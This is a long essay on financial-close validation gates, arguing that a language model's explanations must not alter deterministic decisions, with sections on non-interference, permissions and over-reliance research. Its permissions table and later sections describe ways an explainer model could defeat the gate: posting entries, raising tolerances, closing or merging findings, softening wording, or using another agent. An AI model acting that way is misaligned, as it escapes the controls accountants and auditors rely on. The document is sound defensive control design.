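A report can also fail Rule 0117 when every figure is right. Suppose a company reports sales of $60 million in Europe, $40 million of them in Germany and $20 million in France, and $40 million in the Americas. If its tags place all four figures on the same level, the rule counts Europe's sales twice and gets $160 million instead of $100 million. The error is real, but it is in the structure of the tags, so an explanation that blamed the sales figures would mislead the accountant.

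### When rules have exceptions

Comparing two numbers is easy for a program and for a language model. Exceptions to exceptions are harder. Suppose the group lets a large difference through, with a standard adjustment, if A has a dispatch note from before quarter-end, unless B has a delivery record for the same order that is also from before quarter-end:

allow = (difference ≤ $100,000) or (dispatched before quarter-end and not delivered before quarter-end)

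In the example, the goods had been dispatched and delivered, so the formula returns "block". A reader who stopped at the dispatch note would choose "allow".

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models on 225 cases, many with chains of exceptions. They work for Aethis, which makes the rule engine they compared with the models. One set of cases used an invented law for spacecraft crew. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a licence, unless they are at least 60, but that exemption does not apply to orbital missions. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies, but Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs in March 2026.

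That model got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right. When the researchers ran the seven failed cases ten more times each, it got all 70 answers wrong, so a majority vote would not have helped. A prompt telling the model to consider each exemption separately reduced the number of wrongly rejected applicants from seven to four, but the model then accepted 20 applicants who did not qualify.

A month later the same test gave different results. Under the same names and with the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 got 67 of 68 cases right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. GPT-5.4 missed two of 58 insurance cases in March and none in April. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-5.3 in the meantime, so nobody could repeat its test.

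The evidence that models cannot follow such rules is fairly weak. By April, the strongest models tested had perfect scores on the original insurance cases. The researchers then wrote 20 harder cases. GPT-5.4 answered all 20 correctly at one setting, and Claude Opus 4.7 missed two. The engine's perfect score is also less informative than it seems, because the correct answers came from the same encoded rules that the engine ran.

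The changes between March and April are a stronger argument for a fixed gate, because the March results no longer applied to the model in use in April, even where it had improved. Staying on one version of the model would help as long as the supplier keeps it available. An auditor who wants to replay a decision a year later may no longer have access to that version.

### A model can draft the rules

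Simpson and colleagues still use a language model, but only before any case arrives. The model drafts rules from the law or policy in a restricted format, with a citation to the source of each rule. Ordinary software then converts the drafts into logical formulas. Subject experts write test cases with known answers, and the rules must pass these tests before anyone uses them. A solver, which is a program that evaluates logical formulas exactly, applies the rules to each case.

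The design guarantees only that the engine applies the rules as written. If the model missed or misread a relevant clause, the engine will give the same wrong answer every time. Simpson and colleagues rely mainly on the test cases to catch such errors and treat expert review of the rules as optional. That seems too little for a control over published accounts, because tests cover only the cases someone thought of. Expert review is also practical for a short formula like the one above, which an accountant can read in a few minutes.

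Tests are still useful, particularly for edge cases. Tests of the intercompany rule might include differences of $100,000 and $100,001, a missing balance, a rate from the wrong day, and the $450,000 case with its delivery record.

The engine also needs its inputs in fixed fields, which a person or a model has to fill in. On nine public legal tasks, a model read the text and the engine then applied the rules. Together they got 900 of 949 cases right, more than any of three models working alone. Their lead over the two Claude models was widest on tasks with several conditions to combine. GPT-5.4 trailed by much more overall, mostly because it handled the prompt format badly on the simpler tasks. On six tasks chosen at random, which mostly had one condition, the advantage over the two Claude models was too small to be statistically clear. With only one condition to apply, the result depends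 almost entirely on how the model reads the document, and a misreading makes the gate's input x wrong even though G is exact.

*VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) puts more checks on that step. The system answers financial questions, such as the payment on a loan, and tries to avoid giving a number when the question does not support one. It keeps a library of "contracts", each holding a formula with its required inputs, limits and known ambiguities. Fixed code calculates the answer only after the question passes a series of checks: a contract applies, every input is present, the inputs are within limits, and no convention is still unclear.

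For example, the loan contract takes the interest rate as a decimal, so 6% should be entered as 0.06. If the model enters 6, the limit check blocks the entry. If it enters 0.5, that could mean 50% or 0.5%, so the system prompts for clarification.

The researchers tested VerifiQuant's gates on questions with no single valid answer, for instance because a necessary figure was missing. VerifiQuant still gave a number for 10.4% of them, compared with 27.5% for a system that had the same list of checks in its prompt but no gates. The comparison system named the right problem in 65.4% of cases but took the matching action in only 55.8%, so it sometimes identified a problem without acting on it. On questions that did have an answer, the gates did not improve accuracy.

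In VerifiQuant, a model still chooses the contract, fills in the inputs and judges whether an ambiguity remains. A wrong input passes the checks if it is within the limits. Replaying the stored inputs reproduces the run exactly, but a fresh run from the original text may take a different path. The intercompany check can avoid this problem because both balances already exist as numbers in ledgers. The gate should read them from there and never from a model's summary.

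### What a gate cannot catch

A correct program can apply a bad rule. The FFIEC's guidelines include an example, although they use it to show a good explanation. A quality edit checked that banks paid more than 0.5% a year on certain short-term borrowing. Interest rates had fallen, and one bank was paying its customers 0.25%. That came to $6,250 of interest a quarter on $10 million of borrowing, a correct figure that failed the edit.

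Because the rule was explainable, the bank only had to write a two-sentence explanation. A blocking rule would have stopped an accurate report until someone changed the rule or the figures. Limits that depend on markets or the size of the business go out of date, which is a good reason to make them explainable and review them at fixed dates. They can also become too loose. A $100,000 tolerance that suited subsidiaries trading $50 million a quarter is far too high once they trade $2 million.

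A passing result means only that the figures satisfied the rules the company wrote, so errors that no rule tests for can go undetected. If A posted the $450,000 invoice twice and B also recorded the purchase twice, both ledgers would show $4.80 million and the intercompany check would pass, even though B's ledger would include $450,000 of stock that does not exist. A stock count or a rule that searches for repeated invoice numbers could find the error.

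Some figures depend on judgements that no rule can settle. When an asset is worth less than the amount in the books, accountants must write it down, which is known as impairment. Suppose a business unit is recorded at $120 million and is expected to earn $10 million next year. A simple estimate of its value is those earnings divided by the discount rate minus the expected growth rate. With a 10% discount rate and 2% growth, the unit is worth $125 million and needs no write-down. If expected growth is 1% instead, the unit is worth about $111 million, and the company has to record a loss of about $9 million.

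A gate can check that someone did the calculation, that the arithmetic is right, that the discount rate is within an approved range and that the right person signed, but it cannot determine whether growth will be 1% or 2%. A rule that fixed growth at 2% would make the answer consistent, but not better. For this estimate, the binding control should require a person's documented judgement, and a model's text can at most help that person prepare it.

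### Who may change a rule

Because r is an input to the function, raising the tolerance to $500,000 would clear the $450,000 difference without anyone requesting an exception.

Public rule-makers change their rules slowly and in the open. The FFIEC's lists show when each version of an edit takes effect and whether it is new or revised. XBRL US puts its rules out for public comment before they are approved. According to its *Approximate Public Exposure Periods for DQC Rules and Guidance*, the comment period for version 32, which has eight new checks, runs from December 1, 2026 to January 15, 2027. The Data Quality Committee generally considers approval within 45 days after the comment period closes, and filers should apply the rules within 90 days of approval.

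A company can use the same process without public comment. The controller's department should be responsible for the rule, since it knows why the limit is $100,000. A programmer makes the change, and a third person tests and approves it, so that nobody can both write a rule and release it. Before release, the new version should run on a stored set of past cases, including the $450,000 one, and someone should explain every result that differs. A model can draft the change or suggest test cases, but its account should have no permission to approve or install anything.

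The new version of a rule also needs a start date, and the old version has to remain available because December's decisions must be replayed under December's rules. Ideally, tolerances stay the same between the end of the quarter and the filing. If one blocked item must go through during the close, an authorised exception for that item is safer than a new limit, which would also let through every other difference of the same size.

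## Keeping the explanation from changing the decision in software

Even if a company builds the gate exactly as described, the model could still change the gate's result, because the gate is only one of several programs in the close. Another program might read the model's text and mark the finding as resolved, or the model might run under an account that can edit the tolerance. To prevent this, the software must pass data only from the gate to the model.

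### The order of operations

For the $450,000 difference, the steps would be:

1. The gate reads the two balances, the exchange rate and the rules, and returns "block".
2. The gate writes the decision record, and the storage system seals it so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
3. A separate program sends a read-only copy of the record to the explainer, meaning the language model and the software around it.
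4. The model writes its explanation. The software stores the text in a separate field with the finding's number, the model version and the label "unconfirmed".
5. The accountant's screen shows the record and the explanation side by side. The programs that post, consolidate and file read only the record.

The gate never waits for the explainer. If the model takes ten minutes or returns nothing, the gate still blocks the consolidation, and the accountant still has the finding, the balances and the tolerance.

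A common way to seal a record is to calculate its hash, a short code that depends on every character in the record. Changing $450,000 to $45,000 would produce a different hash. But someone who can edit the record could also recalculate the hash, so the company should keep the hashes in a system that person can't edit.

The explanation also has to stay separate when data leave the database. Finance teams often move findings between systems as CSV files. If an explanation contains a comma that the export program doesn't escape, every later column shifts by one, and the next program could read part of a sentence as the finding's severity. The simplest defence is to leave explanations out of any file that a posting or filing program imports.

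Someone also has to decide which fields the model may write. Microsoft (2026) describes a register that labels every output field as either deterministic or requiring a model. Software copies deterministic fields from the source, and no language model may produce them. For the intercompany finding, the balances, difference, tolerance, severity and result would be deterministic, and only the possible cause would come from the model.

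### Non-interference

Alongside the gate function, d = G(x, r), two more functions describe the steps:

e = E(x, d, r)

L′ = P(L, x, d)

The explainer E produces the text e from the data, the decision d and the rules. The posting and consolidation software P turns the ledger L into the updated ledger L′. Replacing e with any other text must leave d and L′ unchanged.

The equations meet this requirement because neither G nor P takes e as an input. Making sure that the installed software matches the equations is harder. "Any other text" includes empty text, a convincing lie, and an instruction that a supplier has hidden in an invoice description. Because the requirement covers all of these, it does not depend on how often the model is right or whether its answers vary between runs.

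Computer-security researchers call this property non-interference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, modelled a system as a machine that receives a sequence w of commands, each from a particular user. A user can be a program. Group A does not interfere with group B if, for every possible sequence w and every user u in B:

output to u after w = output to u after w with all of A's commands deleted

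Here A is the explainer, and B is the gate and the posting software. Suppose the gate checks the balances, the explainer writes "goods in transit", the accountant reverses the second posting, and the gate checks again. The gate returns "block" and then "allow", and it returns the same two results if we delete the explainer's command. But if the explainer could close findings, then in some sequence the consolidation would go ahead only because the explainer had closed this finding, and the system would fail the definition.

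When we delete the explainer's commands from the sequence, the accountant's commands stay unchanged. But an accountant who had never read "goods in transit" might have posted a different correction. The definition ignores this, and Goguen and Meseguer say they do not try to describe information that users get outside the system. Non-interference therefore covers influence through the software but not the persuasion of reviewers, which needs separate controls.

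The approach is intended to work for manual and mixed systems. A clerk with standing instructions to copy the model's conclusion into a posting file would count as part of the machine, and that arrangement would fail.

A company may want some explanations to go further, for example into the file for an authorised exception, but only after an accountant has read and submitted them. *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, a 1992 report from the research institute SRI, deals with policies of this kind, in which information may pass from one part of a system to another only through a third. The report extends the 1982 definition of noninterference to such policies.

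Non-interference is harder to check than an ordinary prohibition. An auditor can check that the explainer never posted an entry by reading one log, but checking non-interference means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the explanation's text had been different. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* notes that outlawing certain behaviours is not enough to capture security properties, and that these properties tend to be lost as developers refine a system step by step. For example, a developer might make the dashboard show a finding as green when its comments contain the word "resolved". If the consolidation program later starts reading the dashboard's status, the explanation can change the decision even though nobody has changed the gate.

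Auditors can replace the explanation text and see whether anything changes, but they can test only a limited number of texts. A list of every program and account that can read the explanation field is stronger evidence. If no program whose output reaches the gate or the ledger can read the field, directly or through another program, the requirement also holds for untested texts. The company should review the list with every software release.

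### Permissions the explainer must lack

The explainer needs to read the decision record and any supporting documents, and to write to its own field. Anything beyond that could allow it to change the result:

| Permission | What the explainer could do with it in the example |
|---|---|
| Post or edit journal entries | Add $450,000 of stock and the matching debt to B's ledger so that the balances match |
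| Edit rules or tolerances | Raise the limit from $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Close findings | Mark the difference as resolved |
| Change severity | Turn the blocking rule into an explainable one, which a written reason could clear |
| Approve exceptions | Let the consolidation proceed on the strength of its own explanation |
| Write to the decision record | Replace "block" with "allow" |

The access system has to enforce these limits, because the model may not follow a prompt that tells it not to post entries. The explainer also needs its own account, because if it runs under the accountant's login, it has the accountant's right to post.

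An explainer with none of these permissions might still be able to use them indirectly, by sending requests to another AI agent that has them. Oracle's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* warns that individually manageable weaknesses, such as a tool with slightly too much access and the lack of an independent check on the result, can become serious in combination. Oracle's main rule is that an agent never approves its own action. A deterministic layer checks each proposed action against authorisation rules and returns allow or deny.

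Security standards now contain similar requirements. The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* from OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, has 12 chapters containing 191 testable requirements, each assigned to one of three levels. It recommends at least Level 2 for systems that make consequential decisions, which would include most financial reporting systems. According to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, the chapter on AI agents includes human approval for high-impact actions, isolation of the agent's tools, and authorisation checks while the agent runs.

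An appendix to an earlier draft, OWASP's *AI Security Controls Inventory*, deals more directly with decisions that a model must not make. It calls for the application to enforce policy so that model output cannot bypass it, and lists "allowing model-generated output to override hard policy decisions" as a common pitfall. It also warns against reusing a person's credentials for an agent.

The draft requires an approval gate for financial actions, among others, and ties each approval to exact parameters so that nobody can use approval for one action to execute another. Likewise, an accountant's acceptance of a reason during the close should apply only to one finding with specific balances and lapse if either balance changes.

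Companies that cite the standard in their control documents should include the version. Requirement 9.4.3 covered tamper-evident logs in the draft, but in version 1.0 it covers changing agents' credentials on a schedule.

OWASP's standard covers security, so a system could meet every requirement and still have a badly chosen tolerance. It also doesn't determine which checks should be binding. The controller has to decide that before anyone can test whether the model can bypass those checks.

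### A validator for payment files

In TDWI's *What Happens When You Let AI Explain a Validation Failure*, the enterprise architect Arun Mishra describes a system with this separation. His team built a safety gate for payment files in ISO 20022, an international payment message format, ahead of a 2026 migration involving the Fedwire, CHIPS and SWIFT networks. The people reviewing rejected files often did not know the format well. A message such as "Field 70 fails constraint X" was accurate but did not help them decide whether the payment had a real problem, so they passed the question to technical staff.

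The team left the validation rules unchanged and added a second layer, a language model that explains failed checks but has no part in the pass or fail decision. The rules check the file and return a structured result. When a check fails, the model receives that result and explains in plain language what the rule tested, what the check showed and why it matters.

Mishra reports that reviewers escalated fewer ambiguous failures and asked better questions about the rest. He gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

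The team had considered writing a better message for every error but expected that there would always be an unusual case the messages didn't cover. That seems right for a large payment format. But a finance department with thirty binding controls could probably maintain a good message for each and use the model only to suggest causes.

Mishra warns that even slightly softer wording around a finding can influence whether a reviewer escalates it, and that the gate is then no longer fully auditable. He wants the model to describe findings without commenting on them. That is hard to reconcile with also asking it to explain why a finding matters, because the explanation is partly a judgement about severity. It would be safer for the owner of each rule to write that explanation once.

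He also recommends logging the validator's result and the model's explanation separately, so that the team can check over time whether the explanations still match the results.

### The decision packet

*Designing Trust-Aware Hybrid AI Systems with Deterministic Reasoning and LLM Explanations* describes how a team automated that comparison. The team had been replaying identical inputs through a system that used a language model. The decisions stayed the same, but the explanations varied slightly, and one relied on context missing from the inputs. Tighter prompts and a lower temperature reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

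The team then moved the decision into fixed rules. These produce a "decision packet", a small structured record that the model can put into words but cannot alter. For the intercompany check, a packet in this style might be:

```
decision:          BLOCK
fired_rules:       INTERCOMPANY_TOLERANCE
uncertainty_tags:  none
inputs_used:       balance_A, balance_B, exchange_rate
rationale_points:  Difference of $450,000 exceeds tolerance of $100,000
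```

The uncertainty field flags missing or doubtful data with tags such as UNKNOWN, STALE, LOW_EVIDENCE and CONFLICT. In the article's example, a required identity check is missing, so the packet has the tag UNKNOWN and the decision is to defer. An exchange rate from the wrong day could produce the tag STALE.

To compare packets between runs, the software hashes each one. It first puts the fields and lists in a fixed order and leaves out timestamps, since identical decisions would otherwise have different hashes. A financial gate also has to record the time of each decision. It can keep the time outside the packet and calculate a second hash over the packet and the time for the seal.

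Replay testing revealed that the rules ran in the wrong order. A rule for high-risk cases ran before one that was supposed to deny a case regardless, and in some combinations the denial never took effect. Each rule had passed its own test. The article's sample replay test would not catch this error, because it runs the rules twice on the same input and compares the hashes, and both runs would contain the same error. A company should also compare new packets with stored ones that an expert has checked.

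Before the system accepts an explanation, code that does not depend on the model checks three things:

- The explanation gives the same decision as the packet.
- It mentions every uncertainty tag.
- It contains no name, threshold or justification that is absent from the packet's reasons or the structured inputs.

The system rejected one correctly formatted explanation because it cited "sufficient historical behavior trends" as the reason for approval, and the packet contained no such trends. Ordinary code can easily compare decisions, names and numbers, but recognising an invented justification is much harder, and the article does not describe how its checker does this. The article's sample test only confirms that a newly generated explanation passes. A better test would insert a false reason and require the checker to reject it.

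The third check would reject "goods in transit" in the example, since no shipment appears in the packet or the balances. It would also reject "the invoice was posted twice", even though that is true. Strict checking therefore limits the model to restating the rule, but accountants also want suggestions about the cause. A company can provide both by using one field for the restatement, which must pass every check, and another for possible causes, which stays marked as unconfirmed until a person has compared it with the records.

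Some evidence suggests that checking explanations against structured records helps. *Beyond LLM Wrappers* (Kumar GS and Tanniru, 2026) describes a financial system in which a deterministic program calculates payment schedules, a model explains them, and a validation agent checks the explanation against the calculation and the source records. The paper reports that single-model pipelines invented facts such as invoices and discounts in about 7% to 9% of recommendations, and that validation reduced this to below 1%. Both researchers work for Finteract AI, the company behind the system, and the figures come from 15 customer deployments without a randomised comparison. A rate below 1% could still mean several false explanations in a financial close with a thousand findings.

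### When the model affects what the gate checks

The model can also influence a decision before the gate runs. In Kumar GS and Tanniru's design, the model interprets a user's question and chooses what to calculate. They acknowledge that if the model sets the wrong objective, an exact calculation will solve the wrong business problem.

In the close, a model that chose which pairs of subsidiaries to compare could leave out A and B. The gate would then allow everything it received, and every decision record would be correct. Similarly, a model that mapped A's $4.80 million to an ordinary customer account would remove it from the intercompany check.

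A fixed list of required checks prevents the first problem. Before consolidation, the gate compares the decision records with the list and blocks consolidation if any are missing. The list should come from the group's register of subsidiaries, and changes to account mapping should need the same approval as rule changes. Errors in the register can still leave gaps in the list. For example, it will not include a check on a newly acquired subsidiary that nobody has added to the register.

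### Softened wording

If the model writes "A small timing difference remains between A and B," the gate still blocks the consolidation, but the accountant may look less carefully for a duplicate invoice. The risk is greater for explainable rules, because a person can clear them simply by accepting a reason.

The accountant's screen should therefore take the result, amount and severity straight from the decision record and show them in fixed wording above the model's text. The model would not write about severity, and a simple filter could reject phrases such as "minor" or "no action needed". Vasileiou and Yeoh restrict the model further in a system for scheduling problems, where a logic program generates the explanation and the language model only turns it into natural sentences. This gives the model less opportunity to invent reasons, although it could still soften the wording.

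No filter will catch every sentence that could sway a reviewer. For example, "Differences like this usually clear next month" contains no forbidden word and may be true. A company can measure the effect of the model's text by hiding it for a random fifth of the findings under explainable rules. If reviewers accepted 60% of the reasons without the text and 85% with it, the text would be changing outcomes. It might have helped reviewers understand correct figures or led them to dismiss real concerns, so someone would have to investigate a sample from both groups to find out which.

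### Reordered queues

Many systems sort findings by urgency, and a model's score is a convenient way to do it. Suppose a team has eight working hours before a deadline to review 60 findings, and each takes 12 minutes. The team can review 40 of them. If the model scores a finding as routine and ranks it 55th, nobody reads it before the deadline.

A blocking rule limits the damage because the consolidation cannot proceed while the finding is open. Findings that do not block anything, such as unusual journal entries, are more exposed because the order of the list can effectively determine which ones anyone examines.

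The sorting program should use only fields from the decision record, such as the severity and the amount above the limit, and have no access to the explanation. The company can also add a binding control that requires staff to review every finding of a certain kind before consolidation.

Any fixed order still puts some findings last. If the list runs from large amounts to small ones, staff may not read the small errors in any quarter, even if together they are material. Reviewing a few randomly chosen items from the bottom of the list would reduce this risk. Staff may also skip ahead to the findings with the simplest explanations, and no sorting rule can prevent that.

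### Merged and hidden findings

Models are good at summarising, so developers may ask one to combine similar findings. Suppose nine other pairs of subsidiaries have differences that really are due to goods in transit. The model groups the difference between A and B with these and displays "Timing differences, 10 items". An accountant opens two of them, finds the delivery records in order and closes the whole group. Although the model closed nothing itself, its grouping led the accountant to close the finding on A and B without looking at it.

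The gate should give every finding its own number, and staff should have to close each one separately. Fixed code can group findings by rule or by subsidiary for display. Before consolidation, a program compares the numbers the gate issued with those that appeared on the accountant's screen, and blocks consolidation if any are missing. Comparing only the totals could miss an error, because the screen could show one finding twice and omit another. The comparison also has to cover long lists, where a summary might show the first five findings and leave the rest behind a link.

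These defences ensure that every finding appears and that someone acts on each one separately. They cannot make that person read the findings, and an accountant can close ten in under a minute. The software can record how long each one took, but a short time may only mean that the answer was obvious.

### Past explanations and next quarter's tolerance

The slowest route runs through the rules themselves. Non-interference within one quarter does not rule it out, because the gate may apply its rules perfectly in June after someone has used March's explanations to change them. If t stands for the quarter, the company wants:

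rₜ₊₁ = R(rₜ, cₜ)

Here R is the process for revising the rules, and cₜ is the set of causes that people have confirmed from records. The explanations eₜ should not be an input to R.

Suppose the group had 40 intercompany differences between $100,000 and $500,000 over the past year, and the model attributed 38 of them to timing. An analyst reports that 95% of these findings were harmless and proposes raising the tolerance to $500,000. If nobody checked the explanations, the 95% measures only how often the model wrote "timing". With the higher tolerance, the next duplicate invoice for $450,000 would pass without a finding. Software that adjusts limits automatically could raise the tolerance on the same basis without an analyst.

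To prevent this, the company stores the confirmed cause in a separate field that the explainer cannot write to. Each entry must cite evidence, such as a delivery record or the journal entry that corrected the error. Programs and people who propose new limits use only that field, and unconfirmed findings count as unknown. If staff had confirmed only 12 of the 40 causes, 9 as harmless timing differences and 3 as errors, the analyst would have to report the other 28 as unknown, and the case for a higher limit would be weak.

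The same separation should apply to the explainer's own inputs, so the software should send it only confirmed causes from past quarters.

Staff under pressure may still copy the model's answer into the confirmed field and attach the first document they find. A second person can recheck a random sample of confirmations against the original records. Even accurate confirmations cover only the differences the gate flagged, so they provide no evidence about errors below the current limit. The company should also investigate some of the differences that passed before raising a tolerance.

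## When a person may override the control

Occasionally a blocked figure has to go through. The rule may be out of date, like the regulators' edit that flagged a bank's correct interest figure, or there may be no time to reopen a subsidiary's closed ledger before the filing deadline. The company then needs an authorised exception, which is a recorded decision by a named person with authority to let the figure through on stated evidence.

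The software can keep the model's explanation out of the gate and the ledger, but the person deciding on the exception will probably read it. If the group controller lets the $450,000 difference through because of the explanation "goods in transit", the explanation has changed the result even though no program passed it to the gate.

### What an exception should contain

Once a company allows exceptions, the gate needs a third input:

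d = G(x, r, a)

Here a is the list of exceptions in force. The gate allows the step if every rule either passes or has a valid exception. Fixed code can check several conditions before it treats an exception as valid:

| Part of the record | What the software checks | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | The person is on the list for this rule and did not prepare the figure | A's accountant clears A's own error |
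| Evidence | A person has attached a document that the model did not write | The exception relies on the explanation alone |
| Amount | The difference is within the approved amount, and neither balance has changed | Staff reuse the exception for another error |
| Expiry date | The date has not passed | A one-off exception becomes permanent |
| Explanation seen | The screen has logged whether and when it showed the text, and which version | Nobody can tell later what influenced the approver |
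| Later review | A second person has a date by which to re-examine the decision | A bad exception sets the pattern for the next quarter |

The software can confirm that the approver and the preparer are different people, but that does not make the approver independent. A's finance director did not post the invoice but may have a bonus that depends on A's profit, so the group controller would be a better approver. The log can show that an approver never opened the explanation, but the approver may have read the same claim in an email from the preparer. The request form should therefore require the source of each stated reason.

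The later review should normally happen before the next close. If the amount is material, the review has to happen before the filing, since the company might otherwise have to correct published accounts. The reviewer should also count exceptions by rule and by approver. If the same pair of subsidiaries needs an exception every quarter, either the rule is wrong or someone is using exceptions to avoid it.

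### Testing the goods-in-transit claim

Suppose the quarter ends on December 31, B has closed its ledger, and A's accountant asks for an exception for the $450,000 difference. The request includes the model's explanation and a genuine dispatch note dated December 27, which proves only that the goods left A.

The controller checks the carrier's delivery record to see when the goods arrived. B's warehouse signed for them on December 29, so they were not in transit on December 31. B's ledger already includes the delivery, so the controller looks for the cause of the difference in A's postings for the order and finds the same invoice number twice. The controller refuses the exception, and once A has corrected its ledger, the gate allows the consolidation without one.

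An exception could have been reasonable if the goods had arrived on January 3 and A had posted the invoice once. To add the stock and the matching debt, the controller could have approved a group-level adjustment of up to $450,000 that would expire when the company filed that quarter's accounts.

The approver should choose which documents to request, because a preparer who wants the exception or believes the explanation will tend to attach documents that fit it.

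### Do explanations help people catch wrong advice?

In December 2025 the PCAOB's acting chair warned that overreliance on AI threatens auditors' professional scepticism, according to Accounting Today's *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk*. There are few experiments on accountants, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. The comparison uses a standardised mean difference:

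SMD = (average score with explanations − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

People who had AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no AI by 0.52 standard deviations, but they outperformed people who had the AI's advice alone by only 0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people with advice alone. When Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias, this advantage fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI's answer, not its explanation. The articles mainly covered explanations in the form of charts, similar examples and "what if" comparisons, so they are only indirect evidence about explanations written by a language model.

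A small average effect can hide opposite effects on good and bad advice. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from their CVs with help from an algorithm. For three applicants, the algorithm's score was 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how much each qualification counted. The researchers designed the charts to expose the errors, for example by showing good grades counting heavily against an applicant.

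The charts had the opposite effect. People who saw them stayed closer to inaccurate scores, but the charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. People who saw the charts also rated their understanding of the algorithm higher (3.04 versus 2.58 on a five-point scale). Few participants were specialists, but about 40% had some experience as recruiters, and controlling for that experience did not change the main results.

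*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) suggests why explanations can have conflicting effects. In an online experiment, 200 people estimated prices with AI advice, and the researchers counted how often someone abandoned a correct first judgement for a wrong recommendation. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, which directly reduced these switches. But the apparent transparency also increased trust in the AI's competence and led participants to hold the AI more responsible for the result, both of which were associated with more switches. An approver who feels the model shares responsibility may check less, so the exception form should require the approver's own reason and signature.

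Auditors can also trust AI too little. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) gave 98 audit managers evidence that a client's reserve for insurance claims was too low by $28 million, a material amount. The evidence came from either a human specialist or the audit firm's AI system, with either a brief or a detailed account of the method. The managers then proposed an adjustment to the accounts.

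With the brief account, managers proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence came from the AI than when it came from the human specialist. With the detailed account, they relied more on the AI and less on the specialist, so that they relied on both about equally. Commerford and Holman interpret this as better judgement, because the managers were responding to the evidence and not to its source. That seems reasonable for this case, but the experiment did not test whether managers would notice a detailed account that was wrong. A language model can invent detail, so detail alone is a poor reason to approve an exception.

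Uncertainty may also increase reliance on AI. Gies Business (2025), the University of Illinois business school, summarises research in which auditors relied more on AI that learns over time when a task was hard to predict. This may apply to requests for exceptions, which are often the hardest cases in the close.

Explanations have also clearly helped in some experiments. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) describes experiments on visual inspection in manufacturing and medicine. In the first, workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 assessments of whether products had defects. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that influenced that answer. The workers with heatmaps did better.

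*Critical Thinking in AI-Assisted Deontologically-Governed Professional Decision-Making* (Korosec-Serfaty, Léger and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with practising professionals. Minimal explanations improved their analytical reasoning when the AI was consistently reliable. When its reliability varied, uncertainty did more to make them think critically, and adding the model's confidence scores restored little of the explanations' benefit.

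The difference may depend on how easily people can check the explanation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier work, notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the whole task alone. A factory worker can look at the coloured area and see whether there is a scratch, but an accountant who reads "goods in transit" has to get documents from two companies and a carrier to check this. A link to the delivery record would probably help the accountant more than another paragraph of reasoning.

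The work needed to correct an AI suggestion can affect whether people correct it, even when the AI gives no explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. In many finance systems, reviewers can accept a reason with one click, but to reject it they must write to a subsidiary and wait for a reply. A company can reduce this imbalance by requiring reviewers to attach a document when they accept a reason.

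The evidence on accounting is likely to improve. *The Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in AI-Assisted Accounting Fraud Detection* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026) describes an experiment that varies both the AI's accuracy and whether it provides explanations, but the findings are not yet available.

### Remedies before approval

The easiest remedy is to show the approver the finding and the records first and put the explanation behind a button. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) gives some indirect support for this. Participants whose screens included explanations spent more time looking at those and less time looking at the shift plan. They valued the explanations, but their acceptance of the advice and their confidence did not change significantly. A controller might likewise spend time reading the model's explanation when it would be better to check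 the delivery record. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of showing the records first in a financial close.

A stronger version requires the approver to record a judgement before the explanation appears. Researchers call this kind of requirement cognitive forcing, and *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier evidence that it reduces over-reliance. However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that the benefit may not carry over unchanged to professional accounting. Mandatory checks take scarce time, can become a formality, and can make people more attached to a mistaken first view. Approvers may also abandon a correct first judgement, since the measure that Matschak and colleagues used counts people who had judged correctly and then changed their minds.

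For the $450,000 difference, the form could list the four possible causes and "not yet known", with a field for the document that would settle the question. An approver who can choose "not yet known" doesn't have to make an early guess and then defend it. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants could similarly choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

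If a first judgement adds three minutes to each of 60 findings, it uses three of the team's eight hours before the deadline. It is probably better to require a first judgement only for exceptions and for the largest findings under explainable rules.

A second approval helps only if the second person can catch what the first one missed. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each approver wrongly accepts 30% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept 9% of bad requests (0.30 × 0.30). But if both read the same persuasive explanation, the second might accept 80% of the bad requests that the first accepted, and 24% would get through (0.30 × 0.80). The second approver should therefore receive the documents without the explanation or the first approver's conclusion.

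The second person also needs a specific test. Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager at Ooredoo Qatar, writing in ACCA's magazine, describes a 2025 report that EY Canada recalled in May 2026. Its summary valued the world's loyalty points at more than $200 billion, with 30% to 50% unused, but later pages valued the unused points alone at more than $200 billion. Someone presumably reviewed the report before publication. Ghani argues that comparing the figures would have revealed the error, and that traditional reviews are designed to catch human mistakes rather than fabrications.

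### Dismissing 711 warnings at Citigroup

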